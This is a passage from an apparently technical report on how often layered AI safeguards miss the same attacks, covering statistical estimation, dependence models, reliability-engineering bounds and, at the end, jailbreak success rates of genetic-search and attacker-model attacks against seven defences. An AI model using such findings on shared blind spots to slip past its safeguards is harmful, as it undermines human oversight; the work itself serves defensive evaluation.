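Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a failure in stages. They draw 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% that bring a model closest to the failure. They then make small random changes to these prompts, accepting or rejecting each change so that the resulting prompts still follow the original distribution above the cut-off. At the next stage, they again keep the top 10%. To get the final probability, they multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share of failures at the last one.

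Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 runs to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a response of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). The same number of ordinary random tests would have found about one such response. For two safeguards, a developer could put their suspicion scores on a common scale and rank attacks by the higher of the two, since both safeguards miss only when the higher score is below its threshold. Any such estimate applies only to one population of prompts. When Eshra and colleagues changed how they generated prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100.

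Ordinary traffic is a better guide to rates than prompts chosen for being hard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next response. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts that had caused trouble before.

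Even so, one misbehaviour was 21 times as common after release as forecast, mainly because the test environment did not reproduce the real one closely enough. Ordinary traffic also contains few attacks, so finding attacks that two safeguards both miss would require a great deal of traffic.

### Extrapolating from scores

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, offers a way to estimate rates too low to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model gives a harmful response, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given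 score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, it underestimated this risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a curve fitted to all the prompts. This supports fitting the tail directly instead of inferring it from typical cases.

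For two safeguards, the equivalent is to count the attacks that score below both thresholds, tighten the thresholds and see how fast the count falls. Take the two copulas from the earlier comparison, both with a ρ of 0.5, and a test of 10,000 attacks:

| | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected joint misses when each safeguard misses 10% | 324 | 384 |
| Expected joint misses when each misses 1% | 13 | 29 |
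| Forecast joint miss rate when each misses 0.1% | 0.0051% | 0.022% |
| True joint miss rate when each misses 0.1% | 0.0054% | 0.026% |

The forecast assumes that the joint miss rate keeps falling by the same factor. It is slightly too low for both copulas but clearly separates them, which verdicts at a single threshold cannot do. Sampling error is larger than this bias. A count of 13 has a relative error of about 28%, and the forecast depends on the square of that count, so its relative error is about 55%.

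Extrapolation also fails if the safeguards share a blind spot that the test did not cover. Suppose one attack in 20,000 is in a format that neither safeguard can read, so both miss it at any threshold. A test of 10,000 attacks has a 61% chance of containing no such attack. Under the Gaussian copula, the true joint miss rate in the last row would be about twice the forecast. As the thresholds became stricter, the forecast would keep falling towards zero, but the true rate would never fall below 0.005%.

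Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get round any safeguard. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful wording. They could still predict the worst risk among unseen requests, but these included rewordings of requests already tested. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, and they didn't study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

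Because a model's answers vary, attackers can also send the same prompt many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests for which all N tries fail eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a success rate near zero. From 100 samples, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. A joint miss rate per attempt therefore gives little information about how often an attacker would succeed given a thousand tries.

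### When a test finds no dependence

A test that finds no significant correlation may be too small to detect one. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.05, which makes their joint miss rate about six times the product of their individual miss rates. A test of 1,000 attacks will produce 0.6 joint misses on average, and more than half of such tests will find none. The measured φ will then be slightly negative, and a developer who wants to multiply the miss rates will seem to have evidence for doing so.

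To support a claim of independence, a developer needs an equivalence test, which assumes the safeguards are too dependent unless the data show otherwise. The developer decides in advance how much dependence would be harmless, for example an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2. The safeguards pass only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio lies inside that range. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.) When misses are rare, an odds ratio of 2 means the joint miss rate is about twice the product of the individual miss rates.

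A dependent pair must also be able to fail the bound. Requiring φ to be below 0.30 would be useless for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, because their φ cannot exceed 0.27 even if Sonnet missed everything that GPT-5.5 missed. Running the test on a pair already known to fail together exposes this kind of mistake. Yang did this and discarded the 0.30 bound. The stricter test on the odds ratio did not establish independence for any pair.

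Equivalence tests need many attacks because their precision depends on the number of joint misses, which are rare when the safeguards are independent. If two independent safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, it takes about 2,200 attacks to have an 80% chance of passing with odds-ratio limits of 0.5 and 2. If each misses 1%, it takes about 180,000. A developer who only needs to keep the joint miss rate below some limit can use fewer attacks by calculating a confidence interval for that rate directly from the number of joint misses, whether or not the safeguards are independent.

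## Can measurements of pairs show how often a whole stack fails?

In general, a developer can't calculate a stack's joint miss rate from measurements of its pairs, because stacks with very different joint miss rates can give exactly the same results for every pair. Measuring the ten pairs in a stack of five safeguards does take fewer attacks than measuring the whole stack, because two safeguards miss the same attack more often than all five do.

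### The same pairs, three different stacks

Take three safeguards, A, B and C, that each miss half of all attacks. Every pair is independent, so any two of them both miss a quarter of attacks. Let t be the share that all three miss. Then A and B miss 1/4 − t of attacks that C catches, and the same goes for the other pairs. That leaves t for the attacks that only A misses, because 1/2 − t − 2(1/4 − t) = t. All three catch the remaining 1/4 − t. No share can be negative, so t can take any value from 0 to 1/4. The table gives the two extremes and full independence:

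| Safeguards that miss | t = 0 | t = 1/8 | t = 1/4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only A, only B or only C | 0 each | 1/8 each | 1/4 each |
| Only A and B, only A and C, or only B and C | 1/4 each | 1/8 each | 0 each |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose separate fair coin tosses decide whether safeguards A and B miss each attack. If a third safeguard, C, misses whenever exactly one of the other two does, all three never miss together. If a separate coin toss decides C's misses too, all three miss 1/8 of attacks together. If C misses whenever A and B agree, it misses every attack that gets past both, so all three miss 1/4 together. In all three stacks, each safeguard misses half of attacks and any two miss independently of each other, so even unlimited data on pairs can't tell the stacks apart.

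The possible error grows with the size of the stack. For example, suppose three coins are tossed for each attack, and each of seven safeguards is assigned a different coin or combination of coins. A safeguard misses if its coins show an even number of tails, including zero. Each safeguard then misses half of all attacks and every pair is independent, but all seven miss whenever all three coins land heads, which happens 1/8 of the time. Multiplying the miss rates gives 1/128. Multiplying can also overestimate the joint miss rate. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives the highest possible chance that at least one of any number of pairwise independent events happens. If the events are catches, subtracting that chance from 1 gives the lowest possible joint miss rate.

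The ambiguity in the coin-toss example remains at ordinary miss rates. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and every pair has a φ of 0.3, so that any two miss 3.7% together. All three could then miss anywhere from 0 to 3.7% of attacks together. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs gives 2.0%, but the pair data fit every other value in that range equally well.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an attack's difficulty θ is the probability that a safeguard misses it. Two safeguards both miss with probability E[θ²], and m safeguards all miss with probability E[θᵐ]. Measuring pairs gives the average of θ² but not of higher powers. As m grows, θᵐ shrinks to zero for every attack with θ below 1, so the probability that the whole stack fails approaches the share of attacks that no safeguard can catch. Tests of pairs can't distinguish those attacks from ones that beat most safeguards.

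### Sixty-seven models and 17 questions

In June 2026, Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested this on language models' errors. Companies sometimes put a question to several models and pick one of the answers, for example by majority vote. If every model is wrong, no way of picking can give a right answer, so the rate at which all of them are wrong limits how accurate the combination can be. That rate corresponds to the joint miss rate of a stack.

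Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small models with downloadable weights. The main test was MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems whose answers software grades. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and the software marked every model wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Three models of dependence, each fitted to the pairs, predicted much less:

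| Fitted to the pairs | Predicted all-wrong rate |
|---|---:|
| One-factor Gaussian copula, average tetrachoric correlation 0.78 | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, lower tail coefficient 0.69 | 2.6% |
| June count | 5.2% |

The 2,211 correlations for the second row were estimated one pair at a time, and no Gaussian copula could reproduce them all. Chen replaced them with the nearest set that one could reproduce, which lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74 and, if anything, widened the gap.

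An earlier version of the analysis found a far larger gap because of a calibration error. It used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong results, 0.53, in the Gaussian model instead of the tetrachoric correlation. This gave a prediction of 0.16%, which made the count look 32 times as high as predicted instead of 2.5 times.

The remaining gap, a factor of 2.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4), depended on the number of models in the pool. There was no gap for random pairs, because the one-factor model was fitted to pairs, but it grew steadily as the pool increased to the full 67. The one-factor model would have needed a correlation of 0.89 to reproduce the count, much as the price of a CDO tranche could imply a different correlation from the rest of the pool. Chen concluded that every model fails on the same few questions, and that no statistic calculated from pairs can represent them.

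The Clayton copula did hardly better than the Gaussian, although it has strong tail dependence. Tail dependence concerns stricter thresholds, not larger stacks. For m safeguards with the same miss rate p, the Clayton copula gives

P(all miss) = (m·p^(−θ) − m + 1)^(−1/θ),

where θ is the copula's own parameter, not the difficulty of an attack. This falls toward zero as m grows, however strong the tail dependence between pairs. Replacing a Gaussian copula with one that has tail dependence therefore doesn't repair the estimate if some attacks get past everything.

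The pattern seemed to hold for other open-ended tasks. On 63 competitive programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five, or 7.9%. The one-factor model underestimated this rate by a factor of 3.1, and the estimate from the full set of correlations was too low by a factor of 1.7. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, there was no multiple-choice question that all the models got wrong. When Chen removed the options and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers, all 18 models failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%.

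### The fault was in the answer key

In September 2026, Chen published a correction on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026). An audit had traced all 17 mathematics cases to errors in the evaluation. One came from a truncated answer. In the other 16 the grading was at fault, for instance because the reference answer was "x=5" or "864 inches²" in a form that no response could match. The other results changed too:

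| Test | All models wrong, June | All models wrong, after the audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard, a harder set of mathematics problems | 13 of 298 | None |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | None |
| GPQA-Diamond, written answers | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Some programming problems have several correct outputs, and the first grader had not allowed for this. Most of the ten science questions made no sense without their answer options, so the audit kept only the 54 questions that made sense without them. Even for these 54, the result depends on the grading rule. If an answer counts as right only when all five judges accept it, every model still fails four of them. Raters also judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

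The best model's score on MATH-500 rose from 83.6% in June to 98.8%, so the corrections affected many more than the 17 questions. The same caution applies to the smaller counts in the June paper, such as the 16 of 480 questions that 15 models all got wrong, because they also relied on automated grading.

The June analysis had found a real common cause of failure, a fault in the test. It made all 67 models fail on 16 of the 330 questions, and all three models of dependence predicted only about half the resulting rate of joint failure. The data still illustrate how measurements of pairs can mislead, but they no longer suggest that leading models share blind spots in mathematics, code or science. They also no longer count against *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. That paper used a Gaussian copula to calculate how far combining models can reduce errors, and Chen had criticised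 it for setting that limit too low.

None of these numbers can serve as an estimate for safeguards. They describe failures to solve problems, and nobody chose the questions to defeat the models. A stack has perhaps three to six layers, far fewer than 67, so relying on pairs causes a smaller error. A count of zero in 330 is also weak evidence of rarity, because the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%.

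### Adding an all-fail component

Reliability engineers explicitly model a cause that makes every component fail. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) describes one such model, which Atwood published in 1986. In it, components can fail in three ways: individually, through a non-lethal shock that gives every component the same chance of failing, or through a lethal shock that makes all of them fail.

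Chen uses a simpler version without the non-lethal shock. For safeguards, a share π of attacks gets past every layer, and each layer independently misses a share a of the rest:

**P(all m miss) = π + (1 − π)aᵐ.**

For safeguards that each miss 10%, with a φ of 0.3 between every pair, π is 3.2% and a is 7%. A Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.57 and a Clayton copula with a θ of 0.54 fit the same pairs equally well. They disagree as soon as the stack has a third layer:

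| Layers | Independent | Gaussian | Clayton | All-fail component |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3.2% |

Only the Clayton copula has tail dependence, yet it gives slightly lower rates than the Gaussian. Each new layer helps under either copula, but if the last column is right, a third layer helps little and a fourth hardly at all.

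Engineers who study common-cause failures consider this ambiguity routine. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, Lagos and Ávila (2026) set 31 failure models to the same pairwise beta factor, a measure of how often two components fail at once, before comparing repair policies. The models match on every pair but differ in how failures spread to larger groups.

The alpha-factor model avoids relying on pairs by recording group sizes. As *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains, it estimates α_j, the fraction of failures that involve exactly j components. It keeps these fractions separate from each component's total failure rate because engineers usually know a lot about the total and very little about the fractions. A developer can do the equivalent for safeguards by counting how many layers miss each attack.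 In a test of 1,000 attacks on the three-layer stack, the expected counts are:

| Layers that miss | Gaussian | All-fail component |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 791 | 778 |
| 1 | 137 | 176 |
| 2 | 52 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 | 33 |

Every pair has 37 joint misses in both columns, but one column has four times as many attacks that exactly two layers miss. A test of this size would easily detect that difference. The developer loses this information by reducing the test log to a table of correlations.

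If three layers are interchangeable, the log contains only three independent numbers. A model with an all-fail component and a Gaussian copula for the remaining attacks also has three parameters, so the data can't be used to check the model. With only three layers, it is also hard to distinguish an attack that would beat 95% of all possible safeguards from one that would beat all of them. Finally, the fitted π applies only to the layers tested. If the 3.2% consists of prompts in a language that none of the three can read, a fourth layer that reads it could catch them all.

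### Counting the joint misses directly

A developer who only wants to know how often the current stack fails doesn't need a model of dependence. They can count the joint misses and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate, regardless of the number of layers. At the miss rates in the example, 1,000 attacks would produce 20 to 33 joint misses, which is enough for a useful estimate. A model is worth fitting when the developer wants to predict the effect of adding another layer, or when joint misses are too rare to count.

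Other researchers have counted joint failures among language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is more relevant to safeguards because its models acted as judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average φ between judges was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent votes. That formula uses only pairwise correlations, so it can't replace a direct count of how often all nine fail together.

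About half of the confusions on those 51 items were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of items. The judges may share a bias toward that verdict, but disputed reference labels could produce the same pattern. Chen's correction is a reason to read all 51 items before deciding.

Faulty test items make up a growing share of apparent joint misses as a stack gets larger. Suppose 0.5% of the prompts in a test set of attacks are actually harmless, and every safeguard correctly lets them through. Each layer independently misses 10% of the real attacks. With two layers, about a third of the apparent joint misses are faulty items. With four layers, 98% are, because each added layer catches most of the remaining real attacks but still lets through every harmless prompt.

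Errors of this kind are common in published tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' mistakes by hand and found that, on most of the original benchmarks it examined, more than half of the mistakes came from wrong labels or badly written questions. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), between 31% and 37% of the errors of the five most accurate vision models fell on images that the study's judges considered mislabelled. These figures cover the errors of single models, and faulty items are likely to make up an even larger share of the items that every model fails.

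*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into model errors (wrong answers to sound questions), grader errors (right answers marked wrong) and benchmark errors (faults in the question or its reference answer). Apparent joint misses could be sorted the same way. A model error would correspond to a harmful response that every layer let through, and a grader error to a harmless response that the grader labeled harmful. A benchmark error would correspond to a request that was never harmful or whose harm depends on missing context. Only the harmful responses that every layer let through belong in the joint miss rate. A grader can also label a harmful response harmless, which is harder to find because it removes a real joint miss from the list that people check.

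## What can be guaranteed when the dependence is unknown?

A developer can't always count joint misses, for example when another company supplies one of the layers and publishes only its miss rate. The separate miss rates still limit how high or low the joint miss rate can be, whatever the dependence, if they all apply to the same population of attacks.

### The Fréchet–Hoeffding limits

An attack that gets past the whole stack gets past each layer, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest single miss rate. For the lower limit, consider the catches. Layer i catches a share 1 − pᵢ of attacks, so the share that at least one of n layers catches is at most the sum of these, n − Σp. All other attacks get through, which makes the joint miss rate at least 1 − (n − Σp), or Σp − (n − 1). Since it can't be negative either,

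**max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).**

George Boole studied problems of this kind in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding worked out the limits in the 1930s and 1940s. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025) cites as part of its inspiration the use of these limits by Lorenzo Strigini and two colleagues to assess software reliability. Strigini also co-wrote the work on software diversity described earlier.

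If three layers miss 10%, 5% and 2% of attacks, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 2%. The lower limit is zero because the individual miss rates add up to 17%, which is less than 200%. Both limits are attainable. The joint miss rate is 2% if the other two layers also miss everything that the best layer misses, and zero if no attack gets past all three. Multiplying the rates gives 0.01%, so the true joint miss rate could be up to 200 times the product.

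The lower limit is rarely useful because it is zero unless the average miss rate exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 67% for three layers. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, encounter the same problem with chains of AI agents that succeed only if every agent does. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, those rates alone don't guarantee that the chain ever succeeds.

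The upper limit guarantees that a stack is at least as good as its best layer, but the other layers don't improve the guarantee. Adding a fourth layer that misses 3% would leave it at 2%. To claim a lower miss rate, the developer needs evidence about how the layers fail together. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, similarly credits a safeguard only when tests show that it works under realistic failures.

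### Tightening the limits with pairwise rates

Suppose the developer also knows how often each pair of layers fails together. Call the layers A, B and C. Out of 1,000 attacks, A misses 100, B misses 50 and C misses 20. A and B both miss 25, A and C both miss 14, and B and C both miss 10, which makes φ about 0.3 for every pair. If t is the unknown number that all three miss, the other counts follow by subtraction:

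| Layers that miss | Number of attacks |
|---|---:|
| A, B and C | t |
| Only A and B | 25 − t |
| Only A and C | 14 − t |
| Only B and C | 10 − t |
| Only A | 61 + t |
| Only B | 15 + t |
| Only C | t − 4 |
| None | 879 − t |

Because no count can be negative, t must be at least 4 (from the row for C alone) and at most 10 (from the row for B and C). The joint miss rate must therefore lie between 0.4% and 1.0%, compared with 0% to 2% from the single rates. Even the lower limit is 40 times the product of the single rates, so these pairwise rates rule out estimating the joint rate by multiplication.

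A small linear program can find the largest and smallest possible share of attacks that every layer misses. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to a set of linear equations and inequalities. For n layers, the unknowns are the shares of attacks in each of the 2ⁿ combinations of misses and catches. These shares must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce every measured rate.

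Theodore Hailperin proposed this approach in 1965. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) explains that its limits are sharp, meaning that each value between them is possible under some joint distribution. No method can therefore narrow them without more data. The number of unknowns doubles with each layer, but a stack of five layers has only 32, which any standard solver can handle.

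### Adding sampling error

The limits of 0.4% and 1.0% assume that the six measured rates are exact. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow for sampling error by replacing each rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval and letting the linear program use any values inside the intervals. They divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the six intervals, about 0.83% each, so that all six hold at once with 95% confidence.

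With 1,000 attacks, the limits in the example widen to 0% and about 2.2%. The upper limit is above the best layer's measured miss rate of 2% because that rate is also uncertain. The three single rates alone, with the same allowance for error, would give an upper limit of about 3.3%. With 100,000 attacks and the same measured rates, the limits would be about 0.1% and 1.1%.

Measuring more kinds of rates can strengthen the guarantee, as can testing more attacks. On data from a four-step chain of agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.55% to 41.16% by using fourteen measured rates instead of ten. All fifteen rates would determine the joint distribution completely.

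When joint misses can be counted directly, the count usually gives a narrower range than the linear program. For example, seven joint misses in 1,000 attacks would give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.4%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) found a similar advantage for a two-step process. Counting the cases in which at least one step failed gave an average upper limit of 8.6%, compared with 9.9% from combining separate intervals for the two steps and their overlap.

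Fitting a copula is a riskier way to narrow the range. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model has the wrong dependence, its confidence interval can become less reliable as the sample grows. More data narrows the interval around the model's estimate without bringing that estimate closer to the true value. With enough data, the interval excludes the true value, and the developer cannot tell this from the interval itself.

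### The common-cause formula

Engineers often want a single estimate instead of a range, and they get one by modelling the common cause explicitly. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, gives a simple formula for two protective barriers:

**P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁q₂.**

Here q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their separate failure probabilities when it does not. This is the two-layer version of the all-fail component in the previous section.

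If q₁ and q₂ are both 1% and q_cc is 0.1%, the joint failure rate is 0.1% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. The common cause accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Making each barrier ten times as reliable without changing the common cause would lower the joint failure rate only from about 0.11% to about 0.10%.

Sakharov calls the formula illustrative and gives an example of a common cause of failure: the LHC's monitors detect faults in several ways but may all depend on the same equipment to remove the beam. Two AI monitors have the same weakness if both send their alarms to one overworked reviewer.

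Reliability engineers usually express the common cause as a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) splits failure rates this way for industrial safety systems. For two safeguards with the same miss rate p, q_cc is βp, and the joint miss rate is approximately

P(both miss) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

The joint miss rate equals the product of the individual miss rates when β is 0 and the Fréchet–Hoeffding upper limit, p, when β is 1. When misses are rare, β is almost the same as φ, because both are close to the joint miss rate divided by p.

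### Where the value of β comes from

Ideally, engineers would estimate β from records of joint failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* notes that such data are scarce because failure records often cover each component separately. Engineers therefore often rely on judgement. For digital control systems in nuclear power plants, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a scoring method named after Humphreys. Analysts grade a system on categories such as the separation between its components, then convert the total score into a β. A system with the worst grade in every category gets a β of 0.3.

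The scoring method sets that maximum, so a real system can exceed it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program shared all its failures with another, which amounts to a β of 1 for that program. A default value can also be too pessimistic. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry body, published guidance in 2021 that begins by assuming a common software fault disables an entire safety system. Bao and colleagues object that this assumption may understate the safety gained from digital systems.

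*CivicShield*, the proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots, sets its common-cause fraction, β, at no more than 0.15, based on the share of its listed attack types that do not depend on how a layer detects attacks. But those attack types may account for a different share of misses. In the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, the hard ones were only 10% of attacks but 55% of each safeguard's misses. A developer with no joint failure data would do better to report results for several values of β, including 1.

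### A shortcut that underestimates joint misses

*CivicShield* also uses a shortcut to adjust the product of its miss rates for dependence:

P = P_independent^(1 − ρ) × P_worst^ρ.

The shortcut estimates the joint miss rate as P_independent^(1−ρ) × P_worst^ρ, where P_independent is the product of the layers' miss rates, P_worst is the miss rate of the worst layer, and ρ is a "correlation factor" between 0 and 1. For two layers that each miss 10%, a ρ of 0.3 gives 0.01^0.7 × 0.1^0.3, or 2.0%, while the exact identity with a φ of 0.3 gives 3.7%. For two layers that each miss 1%, the shortcut gives 0.04% and the identity gives 0.31%, nearly eight times as much.

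The two formulas disagree because the shortcut's ρ sets how far the answer lies between the product and the worst layer's miss rate on a logarithmic scale, and is not a correlation that anyone can measure from test results. To match a φ of 0.3, ρ would have to be about 0.57 for the 10% layers and 0.74 for the 1% layers. The shortcut also rules out tail dependence unless ρ is exactly 1, because the conditional miss rate for two equal layers is p^(1 − ρ), which falls to zero as p shrinks for any smaller ρ.

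*CivicShield* calls the formula a "heuristic interpolation" and says that its correlation factor needs empirical measurement. However, its published results don't follow from the formula. For the four layers with estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, they compare as follows:

| ρ | Calculated from the formula | Published |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
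| 0.7 | 4.3% | 8.2% |

If these miss rates apply to every attack, the joint miss rate can't exceed 5%, so the last published figure is impossible. The formula itself exceeds this limit when ρ is high enough, giving 30% at ρ = 1.

*CivicShield* also offers a more formal upper bound, which multiplies the product of the miss rates by a correction for how much information the layers share. The bound is not valid for two identical layers that each miss 10%, because their joint miss rate is also 10% but the formula gives 0.01 × e^0.09, or 1.1%.

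### When dependence helps

Positive dependence makes a stack worse because the stack fails only when every layer fails. It has the opposite effect on a process that fails when any step fails. For two steps,

P(at least one fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail).

If the separate failure rates stay the same, more joint failures mean that fewer cases contain a failure at all. Li studied AI agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack, a process that goes wrong if either step does. Li illustrates the contrast with two steps that each fail 5% of the time and a correlation of 0.298, the average measured in the study:

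| | Independent | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one step fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both steps fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

The correlation makes the two-step process about 15% less likely to fail. If the same two components were layers of a stack, they would both fail 6.7 times as often as under independence.

A stack of safeguards can miss attacks, and any single layer can make it refuse a harmless request. Developers would therefore like the layers to miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests. These are separate properties, so a correlation measured on attacks is weak evidence about false refusals.

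With three or more components, positive correlation between every pair does not determine whether the system fails more or less often than it would under independence. Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps fails half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. In one, all three fail together 4% of the time, compared with 12.5% under independence. In the other, at least one fails 96% of the time, compared with 87.5%. Li's general result needs a stronger condition called association. Under association, any two quantities have a covariance of at least zero if neither ever decreases when a component fails.

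Using pairwise data can also produce an upper limit that is too low for a process that fails when any step fails. The sum of the failure rates is always a valid upper limit, but the sum minus the overlap of every pair may not be. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) subtracts the overlaps in an invented example with failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%. Each pair fails together 2% of the time, so the result is 23% − 6%, or 17%. The exact rate is 17.4%, because all three steps fail together 0.4% of the time and the subtraction removes those cases once too often.

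Li's safe alternative is to subtract the shared failures of only enough pairs to connect all the steps without forming a loop. For three steps, that means two pairs, so the upper limit in the example is 23% − 4%, or 19%. Each step after the first then counts only the failures it does not share with one earlier step, so the total can't be too low.

### What every limit assumes

The Fréchet–Hoeffding limits hold for any dependence, but only for the population of attacks that the miss rates describe. Suppose the layer that missed 2% of attacks in testing misses 30% of a new kind, while the other two still miss 10% and 5%. The upper limit on the share of attacks that all three miss rises from 2% to 5%, so the old limit is no longer guaranteed. Confidence intervals don't cover this risk, because they allow only for chance in sampling from the original population. Attackers who adapt their inputs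 to the safeguards make such shifts more likely.

Li tested what happens when the data change. The first step of the process produces a set of possible labels, calibrated to leave out the correct one no more than about 5% of the time. When Li calibrated it on one collection of network traffic and ran it on another, the sets left out the correct label every time in all 12 tests, even though the model's top choice was still right 78% of the time in one of them. The failure was easy to see because nearly all the sets were empty. A safeguard that misses a new kind of attack gives no such sign, because it treats the attack as harmless.

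In September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow was substantially greater than in the worst credible accident that an earlier risk analysis had considered. Engineers revised both the analysis and the protection.

Srivastava proposes recording the exact system configuration behind each piece of safety evidence, along with an expiry date and the components the evidence depends on. If a developer replaces a guard model, any joint miss rate that includes it would have to be measured again, while evidence about unrelated layers could still be used. This handles changes the developer makes, but attacks may change without being recorded.

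## How far do defences against jailbreaks fail together?

The most detailed evidence on jailbreak defences comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who attacked seven safeguards on two small language models. Yang, who studied checks on AI agents, calls this the closest earlier measurement. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but mostly because some requests were easier to get answered, whichever safeguard was used.

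### Seven safeguards and two classes of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, which is easy to jailbreak. They chose a weak target because nobody can measure how safeguards fail together if the safeguards hardly ever fail. They repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily. Both models date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

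The first attack was a genetic search, which improves prompts automatically over many generations. The second used an attacker model, a language model that rewrites its own prompts. Both attacks adapted to the safeguard they faced. Each ran three times against each safeguard on Vicuna, so each figure in the two attack columns below covers 300 attempts. The last column covers 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

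| Safeguard | What it does | Genetic search succeeds | Attacker model succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text that looks abnormal, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
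| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
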